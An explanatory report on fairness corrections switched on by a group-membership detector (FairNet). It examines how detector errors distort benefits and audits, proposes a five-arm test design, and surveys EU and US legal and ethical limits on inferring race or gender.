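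Awasthi and colleagues also tested the method on 1,885 people's records of drug use. One classifier predicted each person's gender from two personality traits and was wrong 40% of the time. Another predicted drug use from other traits. For amphetamines, adjusting with the predicted genders reduced the gap between men and women from 8.5 to 7.6 points among users and from 10.6 to 6.5 points among non-users. The error rate rose from 31.7% to 33.9%. Using the true genders raised it to 35.2%. For cannabis, the gap among non-users widened from 5.2 to 7.3 points. They attribute this to the small sample, since that gap also widened with the true genders.

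### When the detector and the network fail on the same people

Awasthi and colleagues prove with counterexamples that the theorem's guarantee can fail if either condition is violated. A moderate violation of the first condition is enough.

Suppose 1,000 minority and 1,000 majority members should all get a positive prediction, and the network gives one to 70% of the minority and 90% of the majority. A detector then puts 400 people in the wrong group. Its errors could be spread evenly, with 200 in each group, or they could fall on exactly the 400 people the network gets wrong, of whom 300 are in the minority and 100 in the majority.

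| | True groups | Detector's groups, errors spread evenly | Detector's groups, errors on the same people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority recognised | 70% | 74% | 87.5% |
| Majority recognised | 90% | 86% | 75% |

In the last column, the measured gap is the reverse of the real one. A method designed to close the measured gap would help the majority and widen the real gap. The detector has the same overall error rate in both cases, so its accuracy doesn't show the problem.

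Awasthi and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the COMPAS criminal records and the Adult census data. When they corrupted group labels at random for everyone, the results agreed with the theorem. When they corrupted labels only for people the classifier had misclassified, even moderate corruption sharply increased bias on Adult.

A detector that reads the task network's own activations is likely to violate the first condition. The condition is plausible in the examples Awasthi and colleagues give, such as using surnames to predict race and income to predict creditworthiness, because the two predictions rely on different information. FairNet's detector and task network use the same activations, so a blurred photograph could easily mislead both. In CelebA, blond hair is also associated with being female. If a dark-haired man's activations resemble those of a typical woman, the detector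 may flag him as blond and the network may label him "not male".

The theorem also does not cover a detector in live use, because it assumes the true group is known when the system makes predictions. Awasthi and colleagues leave errors at that stage to future work. In the example above, a live detector would find 700 of the 1,000 minority members, a TPR of 70%. But the network already recognises all 700, and the correction would miss the 300 who need it.

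Builders can check the first condition with a labelled test set. For each combination of true label and group, they can compare the detector's error rate on inputs the network gets right with its error rate on those it gets wrong. The two rates should be about equal. Awasthi and colleagues use a related measure. They compare how often a group label and a prediction occur together with how often they would if they were independent, and take the largest difference. It was about 0.03 for the drug data and is 0.21 in the example of overlapping errors.

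### Checking fairness with predicted groups

A system can even look perfectly fair when judged by the detector's groups. In the same example, suppose the detector misses 200 of the 300 misclassified minority members and wrongly flags 200 majority members, 100 misclassified and 100 correctly classified. The network then recognises 80% of each predicted group, although the true rates are still 70% and 90%. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves with counterexamples that equal treatment of predicted groups does not imply equal treatment of the true groups.

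Comparing predicted groups can hide most of an accuracy gap, even when the detector's errors are unrelated to the network's. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that the estimated effect for each predicted group is a weighted mixture of the true groups' effects. Suppose that a network is 78% accurate on a minority and 96% accurate on the majority, and that only 22% of flagged inputs come from the minority, as with FairNet's detector when the minority makes up 1% of inputs. The network's accuracy on the flagged group would be 0.22 × 78 + 0.78 × 96, or 92%, so the 18-point gap would appear to be about 4 points.

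Real errors can also inflate a gap. Xin and colleagues linked the self-reported race of North Carolina voters to car insurance premiums by postcode area. Errors in predicted race varied with an area's income and racial make-up, and were still correlated with premiums after the researchers controlled for other factors. The estimated disparities were too small in some analyses and too large in others.

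Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, found that audits of online advertising that ignore errors in predicted race can miss real bias when the sample or the bias is small. Their method adjusts the results using known error rates. If no true labels are available for the people in the test, *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) cites a method by Bharti, Yi and Sulam that calculates an upper limit on the true gap from the detector's error rate and the results for predicted groups.

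### Predicted groups in a fair ranking

Errors in predicting group membership can leave a group worse off than no intervention would. In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) tested a ranking algorithm that LinkedIn developed for recruiters' candidate searches. The algorithm reorders candidates so that each group's share of the top places matches its share of the population.

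The researchers used three real rankings: 3,251 chess players, 3,308 founders of US start-ups and 1,115 showjumpers. The people ranked had stated their gender. Three paid workers judged each person's race from a photograph, and the researchers used the majority's answer. They then compared each original ranking with a reordering based on these labels and with four reorderings based on predicted race and gender. Three of the four used predictions from names, and the other used predictions from photographs.

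With the workers' and self-reported labels, the algorithm gave every group close to its proportional share. With predicted labels, the chess rankings were much less fair, and one was less fair than the original ranking. In that case, the software had labelled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic men, and three Hispanic men as White. The algorithm reserves places for the highest-ranked people with each label, so places meant for Hispanic men could go to White and Asian players. The actual Hispanic men got a smaller share of the top places than in the original ranking.

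Other errors had different effects:

- **Founders.** All five people whom the software labelled as Hispanic men were White or Asian, so actual Hispanic men did not benefit from the correction. One tool mislabelled three high-ranking Black men, and the algorithm compensated by moving two low-ranking Black men close to the top. Black men were then overrepresented.
- **Showjumpers.** Some tools labelled White women as Asian men. The algorithm moved these women up to fill the Asian men's share, while Asian men remained underrepresented.

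Ghosh and colleagues also report that some groups, such as Hispanic men among the showjumpers, were disadvantaged after the reordering but not before it. Some of these groups were very small, so a few labels could change the result.

Simulations with made-up scores varied the accuracy of the predicted groups from 10% to 100%. Fairness generally improved with accuracy, but at low accuracy some reordered lists were less fair than the originals. A standard measure of how well a ranking puts the highest scorers first hardly changed in any of the experiments, so someone who checked only that measure would not have noticed the harm.

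A ranking has a limited number of top places, so wrongly labeling one person can push someone else down. FairNet corrects each photograph separately, so a mistaken flag affects only the person in that photograph. The ranking study is therefore a closer guide to systems with limited places, such as a list of students for college advisers to contact, than to FairNet.

### Who gets the wrong label

Tools that infer demographic groups misclassify some members of a group more often than others. The best recent evidence concerns software that predicts race from names and addresses. In *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, Dasanaike (2026) tested a common method on more than 38 million registered voters in six US states. The method uses the racial make-up of the voter's neighbourhood and of people with the same surname and first name.

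The method correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women, and 85.8% of Hispanic men but only 79.0% of Hispanic women. Much of the difference came from women who shared a surname with a partner of another race. In North Carolina, where old voter files record earlier surnames, the method correctly classified only 10.9% of such Hispanic women. When Dasanaike used their previous surnames instead, the figure rose to 50.6%.

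These women also differed politically from other women of the same race, so the errors did not average out. A statistical technique meant to correct for uncertain race nearly doubled the estimated gender gap in party support among Asian voters. The technique assumes that a person's surname doesn't help predict their politics once we know their race and where they live, which is similar to Awasthi and colleagues' first condition.

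Dasanaike derives a formula for this kind of error, and it carries over to a detector. Let m be the share of the minority that belongs to a harder-to-detect subgroup. Let a₁ be the detector's TPR for that subgroup and a₂ its TPR for the rest of the minority, and let g₁ and g₂ be their gains from the correction. Then

gain among flagged minority inputs − average gain for the minority = [m(1 − m)(a₂ − a₁) ÷ (m a₁ + (1 − m) a₂)] × (g₂ − g₁)

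Blond men make up 6.8% of the blond people in CelebA's test set. Suppose the correction raises their accuracy by 9.2 points and does nothing for blond women, and the detector finds 60% of the men and 96.6% of the women. Its overall TPR is still 94.1%. The average gain across all blond people would be 0.62 points, but the formula gives a difference of −0.23, so the blond people it flags gain only 0.40 on average. The system delivers 60% of the possible benefit, even though the detector finds 94% of the minority. The improvement in FairNet's worst-group accuracy suggests that its detector found more than 60% of blond men.

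Other work finds similar patterns:

- **Income.** *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) found that software using surnames and addresses misclassified about 40% of Black voters in North Carolina's poorest areas and over 65% in the richest. A language model's errors did not rise with income. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) found that for Black voters in three states, including North Carolina, a language model only about halved the effect of income.
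- **Missing labels.** In *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), a tool that used only surnames labelled 82% of Black voters as White. A language model called Haiku gave no label to 75% of Black voters, compared with 18% of Hispanic voters. If a detector worked this way, the people without a label would get no correction.
- **Stereotypes.** Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, asked a language model to infer the age, gender and country of 1,057 ChatGPT users from their messages. It took half of the women for men and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. The researchers found that the model tended to read technical topics as male and contemporary interests as young.

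None of these tools reads the hidden layers of a task network, so their error rates do not apply to FairNet. But the errors of FairNet's detector probably have a similar cause. A detector learns what is typical of a group, so it tends to miss atypical members and flag outsiders who resemble typical ones. If the people it misclassifies also respond differently to the correction, the formula based on averages will give the wrong answer.

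### A test with five arms

The most direct way to find out is to run the same trained correction on the same labelled test set under five conditions:

1. **No correction.** Every input gets the original network's answer.
2. **Always on.** Every input gets the correction.
3. **Detector.** Only inputs that the detector flags get the correction.
4. **True group.** Only actual minority members get it, according to their recorded labels.
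5. **Random.** The system picks inputs at random and corrects as many as the detector would flag.

Testing all five arms takes only two runs, because a hard switch gives every input either the corrected or the uncorrected answer. Builders can store both answers and the detector's score for each input, then calculate each arm's results in a spreadsheet.

Each comparison between arms answers a different question:

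| Comparison | What it shows | Published for FairNet on CelebA? |
|---|---|---|
| Always on and no correction | How much the correction helps or harms each group on average | Partly: overall accuracy, WGA and EOD |
| True group and no correction | What the correction could achieve if detection were perfect | Yes, but with a separately trained correction |
| Detector and always on | What the gate saves for the majority and loses for the minority | Yes, but not for each group |
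| Detector and true group | The cost of detection errors | Only with two different corrections |
| Detector and random | Whether it matters whom the detector picks, or only that fewer people get the correction | No |

An uncorrected arm is important even if the correction is a standard method. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied one such method to models for lending, education and other uses. The method narrowed the gap between groups in 9 of 14 cases where the gap was large, but widened it in 3 of 4 cases where the groups were already nearly equal. The study used recorded group membership, so detection errors did not cause the widening.

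Zhou and colleagues did not test correcting people at random, but we can calculate the expected result from their other figures. At a base rate of 15%, their detector flags 17% of people. Correcting a random 17% should produce 17% of the effect of correcting everyone, which would give an overall accuracy of 95.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 79.5%. Correcting the people the detector flagged gave 95.9% and 86.2%, so it matters which people are corrected.

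The closest the paper comes to this test is a detector trained on useless labels, which flagged both groups at similar rates and barely changed worst-group accuracy. But it flagged only about half as many people as the normal detector, so their results are not directly comparable.

### Matching the random arm within each group

A purely random arm cannot test the average formula, because it flags far fewer minority members than the detector does. A second version solves this by picking people at random within each group. For FairNet, it would correct a random 94.1% of blond people and a random 3.45% of everyone else. The formula assumes these conditions. If the detector's results differ from this arm's by more than chance, the people the detector flags must respond differently from the rest of their group.

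For the minority, Zhou and colleagues' figures allow a partial comparison. Always applying the correction raised worst-group accuracy by 9.2 points. If the detector found members of the worst group at its overall TPR, and they responded like the rest of that group, then worst-group accuracy should be 77.9% plus the TPR times 9.2:

| Threshold | Expected WGA | Reported WGA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87.0% | 86.9% |
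| 0.4 | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| 0.5 | 86.6% | 86.2% |
| 0.6 | 84.6% | 85.7% |
| 0.8 | 83.7% | 82.1% |

The largest difference is 1.6 points, or about three of the 180 blond men if WGA refers to them. The formula works reasonably well for the minority, but this comparison doesn't measure how well it works for people the detector flags by mistake.

Random flags also cannot show how harmful a detector's real mistakes are. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) used random triggers to test voice assistants that can listen while they talk. Normally, when a detector picks up an interruption, the system adds a vector to the model's activations to make it attend to the user. The researchers added the vector at random moments when nobody had interrupted, and answer quality fell gradually as these false triggers became more frequent.

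That is useful evidence that an occasional false trigger is not disastrous. But a real detector would make its mistakes at particular moments, such as when the user coughs or somebody talks in the background, and the vector could have a different effect then. Testing that would require recordings of those sounds and the detector's errors on them.

### Reporting correct flags, false flags and misses separately

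The five arms still produce averages, so the results also need to be broken down by what the detector did. At FairNet's published error rates, CelebA's 19,962 test photographs would divide as follows:

| | Photographs | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 2,503 | How much the correction helps the minority members it reaches |
| False flags | 597 | What it does to majority members who should not have received it |
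| Misses | 157 | How much it would have helped the minority members it did not reach |
| Correctly left alone | 16,705 | What the gate spares the rest of the majority |

For each row, builders should count the wrong answers that the correction fixes and the right answers that it breaks. For the last two rows, these are the changes the correction would have made if it had been on. Both answers are already stored, so this takes no further computing.

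In an invented example, two systems both use this detector:

| | System A: fixed | System A: broken | System B: fixed | System B: broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 40 | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| False flags | 5 | 8 | 5 | 38 |
| Total | 45 | 18 | 75 | 48 |

Both systems make 27 fewer errors than the uncorrected network, so their overall accuracy is identical. System B helps more of the minority, but it also gives wrong answers to 38 people (6% of the 597 flagged by mistake) who had the right answer before. Some people might still prefer System B, but they couldn't make that choice from overall accuracy. Worst-group accuracy alone would make System B look better without showing these 38 new errors.

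Testing should also cover the people the detector misses. If the correction would have fixed 30 errors among the 157 people missed but fixes only 40 among the 2,503 flagged, the detector is missing the people who most need help. Lowering the threshold might then be worthwhile even if it adds many false positives.

False flags are rare, so a small test set will not contain enough of them to measure the harm. With 597 false flags, System B's net loss of 33 correct answers has a margin of about ±13, roughly twice the square root of the 43 changed answers. That margin is small enough to show that the harm is real. A test set of 1,000 photographs would contain only about 29 false flags, and a 5-point loss among them would amount to one or two people.

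Builders can find more wrongly flagged people more cheaply by running the detector on a large collection of unlabelled inputs, taking a random sample of the inputs it flags, and paying annotators to label only that sample. At a base rate of 1%, about 78 out of every 100 flagged inputs would be false positives. This provides enough wrongly flagged people to measure the correction's effect on them, though it does not measure the FPR or reveal any misses.

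It also helps to check who is flagged by mistake. CelebA has separate labels for brown, black and grey hair, so its users could see whether most false flags fall on people with one of these hair colours, and whether the flags harm men and women equally. In a system that detects race, the false flags might fall mostly on another minority, whose members would then get a correction designed for a different group. Results for small subgroups need confidence intervals.

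If the test shows that false flags do harm, the simplest response is to raise the threshold, but that also leaves more of the minority without help. The builders could instead retrain the correction using the majority members whom the detector wrongly flagged in the training data, penalizing it whenever it changes a correct answer. They would then have to repeat the test on new data, because the retrained correction may also help the minority less.

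## Legal and privacy limits on inferring group membership

Even if a correction never gave anyone a wrong answer, the detector would still create new information about each person by predicting which group they belong to. For example, the network's activations may contain signs of a loan applicant's race, but nobody can easily read them until someone trains a detector.

Immediately deleting each score reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. FairNet needs about 50% more computation for a flagged photograph, so someone who could time its answers might work out whom it had flagged. Anyone with access to the detector and the original records could also recompute the scores.

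### What else the score could do

The detector's score switches on a correction, but a company could also use it to offer flagged people worse terms or show them particular adverts, and a government could use it to watch them more closely. None of these uses would require changing the detector, and a more accurate detector would be more useful for them too.

Companies already infer their users' group membership. Imana and colleagues report that LinkedIn estimates its users' ages from graduation dates and their gender from first names. After a settlement with the US Justice Department in 2022, Meta built a system that uses names and locations to estimate the racial make-up of the audience an advert has reached, then adjusts delivery to reduce bias. Meta introduced it for housing adverts in January 2023 and for job and credit adverts later that year. This is a documented use of inferred race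 to help people, but it works on whole audiences, whereas FairNet changes the result for one person.

Imana and colleagues describe audits that ran pairs of adverts at the same time for the same audience. Meta's software delivered job and housing adverts unevenly by race and gender, even when the advertiser had targeted all groups equally. The audits measured who saw the adverts, so they do not show that the software explicitly estimated anyone's race.

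In a 2025 experiment by Neplenbroek and colleagues, some of a language model's answers reflected the group it had assumed for a simulated user. The model that Zaman and Garimella tested in 2026 inferred some traits of real ChatGPT users, but this does not show that ChatGPT answered those users differently as a result.

It would be technically easy to use a detector on hidden layers to give a group worse service, target it or monitor it, but none of these studies documents anyone doing so.

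### EU law on inferred traits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data. According to the notes in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, these cover a person's race or ethnicity, health, genetics, religious or philosophical beliefs, political views, sex life, sexual orientation and trade union membership, as well as biometric data used to identify someone. Gender, age and hair colour are not listed, so only the GDPR's ordinary rules apply to them.

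Organisations may not process special-category data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that this rule can also cover inferences. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has said the same, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about Meta that the rule covers any processing that can reveal such information. A detector's estimate of someone's race would therefore probably count, even if the person had never stated their race. Deleting the score immediately would probably not avoid the rule, because the ruling covers the processing itself.

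The GDPR may soon change. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that EU governments agreed their position on a package of amendments on 21 October 2026. They would leave the definition of personal data largely unchanged but make it easier to train AI on personal data. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations would follow, so the existing rules still apply.

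### The EU's allowance for correcting bias

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, originally allowed only providers (developers) of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, to use special-category data for work on bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, replaced that provision with Article 4a. It extends the permission to deployers (users) of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems, if the bias is likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

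The permission is exceptional and covers only what is "strictly necessary". EU data protection authorities had asked for that limit in January 2026, as the National Law Review reported. There are six further conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
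3. Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary and why other data would not have worked.

The GDPR continues to apply alongside these conditions, and the extended permission does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

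The conditions suit training much better than live detection. A team could collect race labels for a sample of people, use them to train and test a network, and then delete them. A gated correction requires estimating the race of every new person for as long as the system runs. Such continuous estimation is hard to describe as exceptional, and the bias is never permanently corrected, because each correction depends on a new estimate.

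The team would also have to explain why a method without live detection was not good enough. On CelebA, Group DRO, which does not estimate anyone's group when deployed, did slightly better on the worst group than FairNet's gated correction, though its overall accuracy was 1.9 points lower. A regulator might reasonably ask whether a 1.9-point gain in overall accuracy makes it strictly necessary to estimate everyone's race.

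### The ban on biometric categorisation

Detectors that analyze faces or voices are subject to a stricter rule. *Prohibited practices*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that Article 5 of the AI Act has banned some uses of AI since 2 February 2025. One ban covers systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political views, trade union membership, sexual orientation or sex life.

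The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, give examples. A system that claims to infer race from someone's voice is illegal, but one that sorts people by skin or eye colour is not. Estimating age, gender or ethnicity from faces counts as sorting individuals, which is one of the five conditions for the ban. (The Future of Privacy Forum's summary appears to put this example on the wrong side of the line.)

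An exception allows labelling or filtering lawfully acquired collections of biometric data. The Commission explains that such labels can help developers ensure that training data represents every group. No similar exception covers correcting bias while a system is in use, and Article 4a does not create one.

The ban also does not cover a system whose sorting is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. A filter that shows shoppers how a product would look on them could qualify. A gated correction might count as ancillary, but it would be difficult to show that it is strictly necessary, because the network can run without it.

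For some typical detectors, the texts seem to lead to these results:

| Detector or labels | Special-category data? | Banned? |
|---|---|---|
| Race, estimated from a face in live use | Yes | Probably |
| Race, estimated from a written loan application | Yes | No, because it uses no biometric data |
| Race labels on lawfully acquired training photographs | Yes | No, because of the exception |
| Skin colour, estimated from a face | Possibly, if it reveals race | No |
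| Hair colour, estimated from a face | Not normally | No |

FairNet's experiment on hair colour would therefore probably be legal in a live product, but the same design would probably be illegal if applied to race. Detecting skin colour may sometimes be better than detecting race, because a network that fails on dark skin may do so whatever the person's race. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that it is unclear how the ban will apply to systems that avoid explicit inference and still produce similar results.

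Under the GDPR, explicit consent can make it lawful to process sensitive data, but the text of the ban has no exception for consent. The Future of Privacy Forum says regulators still need to explain how the two laws fit together.

### US law: treatment and impact

US discrimination law distinguishes two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, as when an employer rejects women because they are women. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a group without adequate justification. For example, an employer may be liable if its strength test excludes most women and the job does not require that much strength.

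A detector can help reduce disparate impact, but using it to decide who gets a correction may itself be disparate treatment. If two applicants are otherwise identical and the system changes one applicant's result because it predicts that she is Black, her predicted race has affected the decision. Using a prediction instead of her actual race probably makes little difference.

An employer can break discrimination law even when it is trying to avoid discrimination. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven, Connecticut, had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because few minority candidates would have qualified for promotion, and it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city did not have strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit. Since 1991, the Civil Rights Act has also forbidden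 employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. If a court treated an AI screening tool as an employment test, a correction triggered by predicted race could easily break that rule.

A company could reply that its correction makes the tool equally accurate for everyone and favours no group. This is a serious argument because FairNet's correction can turn a positive prediction into a negative one as well as the reverse, but it is unsettled whether courts would accept it.

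*FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, following other agencies. The commission argued that these claims in effect require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The agencies' decisions do not repeal the law. Burrows, who formerly chaired the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the Civil Rights Act still protects workers from AI tools that create unfair barriers.

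A company might therefore face less pressure from federal agencies to fix unequal results but still risk a lawsuit if it uses race to fix them. Avoiding race altogether may also carry some legal risk. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) describes a dispute in Montgomery County, Maryland, where students from more affluent schools need higher test scores to enter a lottery for places at selective schools. Parents say the policy, though neutral on its face, was meant to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans. Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students were not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants.

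In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that a race-neutral policy intentionally discriminates against it. The ruling could affect employment law, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*. If the Court decides that a group does not have to show such harm, it may become easier to challenge a detector that flags poor neighbourhoods to change results by race. The legal risk should be much lower for a detector that flags pacemakers because they confuse a diagnosis.

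### Is it right to infer someone's group?

The main argument for having group information is that people cannot find disparities without it. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto et al., 2021) describes an algorithm that estimated patients' need for care by predicting what their care would cost. African-American patients tended to cost less than white patients with the same level of need, so the algorithm underestimated their need. Finding this problem required data on patients' race, even though predicting need more directly would not.

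Outside auditors often have no data on people's race. Imana and colleagues point out that only a few US states publish voter records that include race, so auditors elsewhere infer it. They cite a study of Uber users in which inferred race overstated some disparities and understated others, but could still be useful for showing their direction. EU lawmakers describe detecting and correcting bias as a substantial public interest.

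The main argument against inferring group membership is that it takes away people's control over how others classify them. People can leave a question on a form blank or correct a mistake, but they may not know about a detector that classifies them. The Commission warns in its guidelines that companies can extract sensitive information from biometric data without people's knowledge, and that this may lead to someone being refused a service because of their presumed race.

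If a system deleted every score immediately, people would never learn that it had flagged them. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, mentions that Uber drivers have defended their rights as workers by using their GDPR right to request their data. A similar request here would find no scores. Builders could reduce this problem by telling users that the detector exists and letting them turn it off.

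The argument from measurement is strong, but measuring an accuracy gap does not require classifying every user. If accuracy were 96% for one group and 78% for the other, an auditor could measure the gap to within about six points using 200 volunteers from each group. This margin does not account for any differences between the volunteers and other users. A gated correction does have to classify every user, and whether that is justified depends on how much better the correction works than the alternatives.

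### Whose label counts as true

So far, this report has counted a flag as a false positive when the person is outside the minority. For race and gender, there may be more than one correct answer about whether someone belongs to the minority. People may describe their race differently from how strangers would, and official categories vary between countries. Someone's gender identity may differ from their legal record or from what an observer would guess from a photograph.

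Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, distinguish a concept from the way people measure it. Even measuring height involves choices, such as whether to count hair or shoes, and men exaggerate their height on dating sites more than women do. Concepts that nobody can observe directly, such as socio-economic status, require more assumptions. People may also disagree about what a concept means. Jacobs and Wallach make this point about fairness and argue that such disagreements are about values, so people should debate them openly instead of hiding them in the mathematics. The same applies to disagreements about what race and gender mean.

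The choice of label can change a detector's error rates considerably. Suppose that, of 1,000 people, 150 describe themselves as members of a minority and observers label 150 as members, but only 120 people are in both sets. Suppose also that a detector trained on the observers' labels has FairNet's published error rates when judged by those labels, and that among people with the same observer label, its scores don't depend on how they describe themselves.

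| Who considers them members of the minority | People | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both themselves and observers | 120 | 113 |
| Observers only | 30 | 28 |
| Themselves only | 30 | 1 |
| Neither | 820 | 28 |

The detector has a TPR of 94%, an FPR of 3.4% and a precision of 83% when judged by the observers' labels. When judged by how people describe themselves, the same flags have a TPR of 76%, an FPR of 6.6% and a precision of 67%. Collecting more observer labels would not close this difference, because observers' labels and self-descriptions measure different things.

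Which label to use depends on the purpose. Imana and colleagues report that Airbnb has people judge the race of its users from their names and photographs. That makes sense for studying discrimination, because a host who discriminates is reacting to the race they perceive. If a face recognition network fails on dark skin, observers' judgements or a direct measurement of skin colour may predict its errors better than self-description does. But a college that wants to know how well it serves students who identify as Indigenous should ask students how they identify.

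Sometimes no available label is right, as when a detector that can only output "male" or "female" classifies a non-binary person. Bakalar and colleagues also note that face classification raises ethical problems even when it is accurate for many groups. Anyone who reports a false positive rate for race or gender should at least state who assigned the labels and what they were asked to judge.

### Alternatives to inferring the group

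Three alternatives avoid estimating each user's group:

| Approach | Whose group the system needs to know | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Asking people | Users who choose to answer | Help for people who do not answer |
| Using the attribute only in training | People in the training and test data | The ability to correct only the minority |
| Correcting everyone | Nobody's in use, though training may need labels | Some accuracy for the majority, if the correction harms it |

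**Asking people** about their group membership lets them decide whether to disclose it. Meta and LinkedIn have invited users to state their demographic traits, according to Imana and colleagues, but many platforms do not ask at sign-up because of privacy concerns and the risk of misuse. If 40% of the minority answered truthfully and nobody else claimed to belong to it, the gate would have a TPR of 40% and an FPR of zero. It would deliver 40% of the benefit of correcting the whole minority, assuming that those who answered gained as much as the rest. Every flag would be correct, whereas only 22% of the flags from FairNet's detector would be correct for a group that made up 1% of users.

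People who fear discrimination may be the least willing to say which group they belong to, and others may answer falsely if the correction brings an advantage. Keeping the answers on users' own devices might help, and Apple has analysed demographic data this way to avoid collecting it centrally. In the US, asking people for their group does not remove the risk of a disparate-treatment claim, because the result still depends on that group.

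**Using the attribute only in training** has the best practical record. Bakalar and colleagues find that the most successful fairness work in real products has mainly added better training data. After researchers showed that IBM's software often misclassified the gender of dark-skinned women, IBM trained a new version on more representative data and reportedly cut the error rate for that group almost tenfold. Jigsaw, a company related to Google, had a classifier that labelled harmless comments as toxic if they contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Jigsaw improved the classifier overall by adding more neutral sentences with those words to the training data.

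In these cases, making the system fairer also made it more accurate. Where the two goals conflict, a single network has to use one compromise for everyone, as Group DRO did on CelebA. Training still requires group labels for some people, but a team can get their consent, and the system does not have to estimate anyone's group later.

**Correcting everyone** is reasonable when the correction does little harm, and it avoids singling anyone out when the model is in use. FairNet's always-on correction loses 1.7 points of overall accuracy on CelebA. A team could accept that loss or retrain the correction to do less harm. If retraining made it nearly harmless to the majority, there would be little reason to infer anyone's group.
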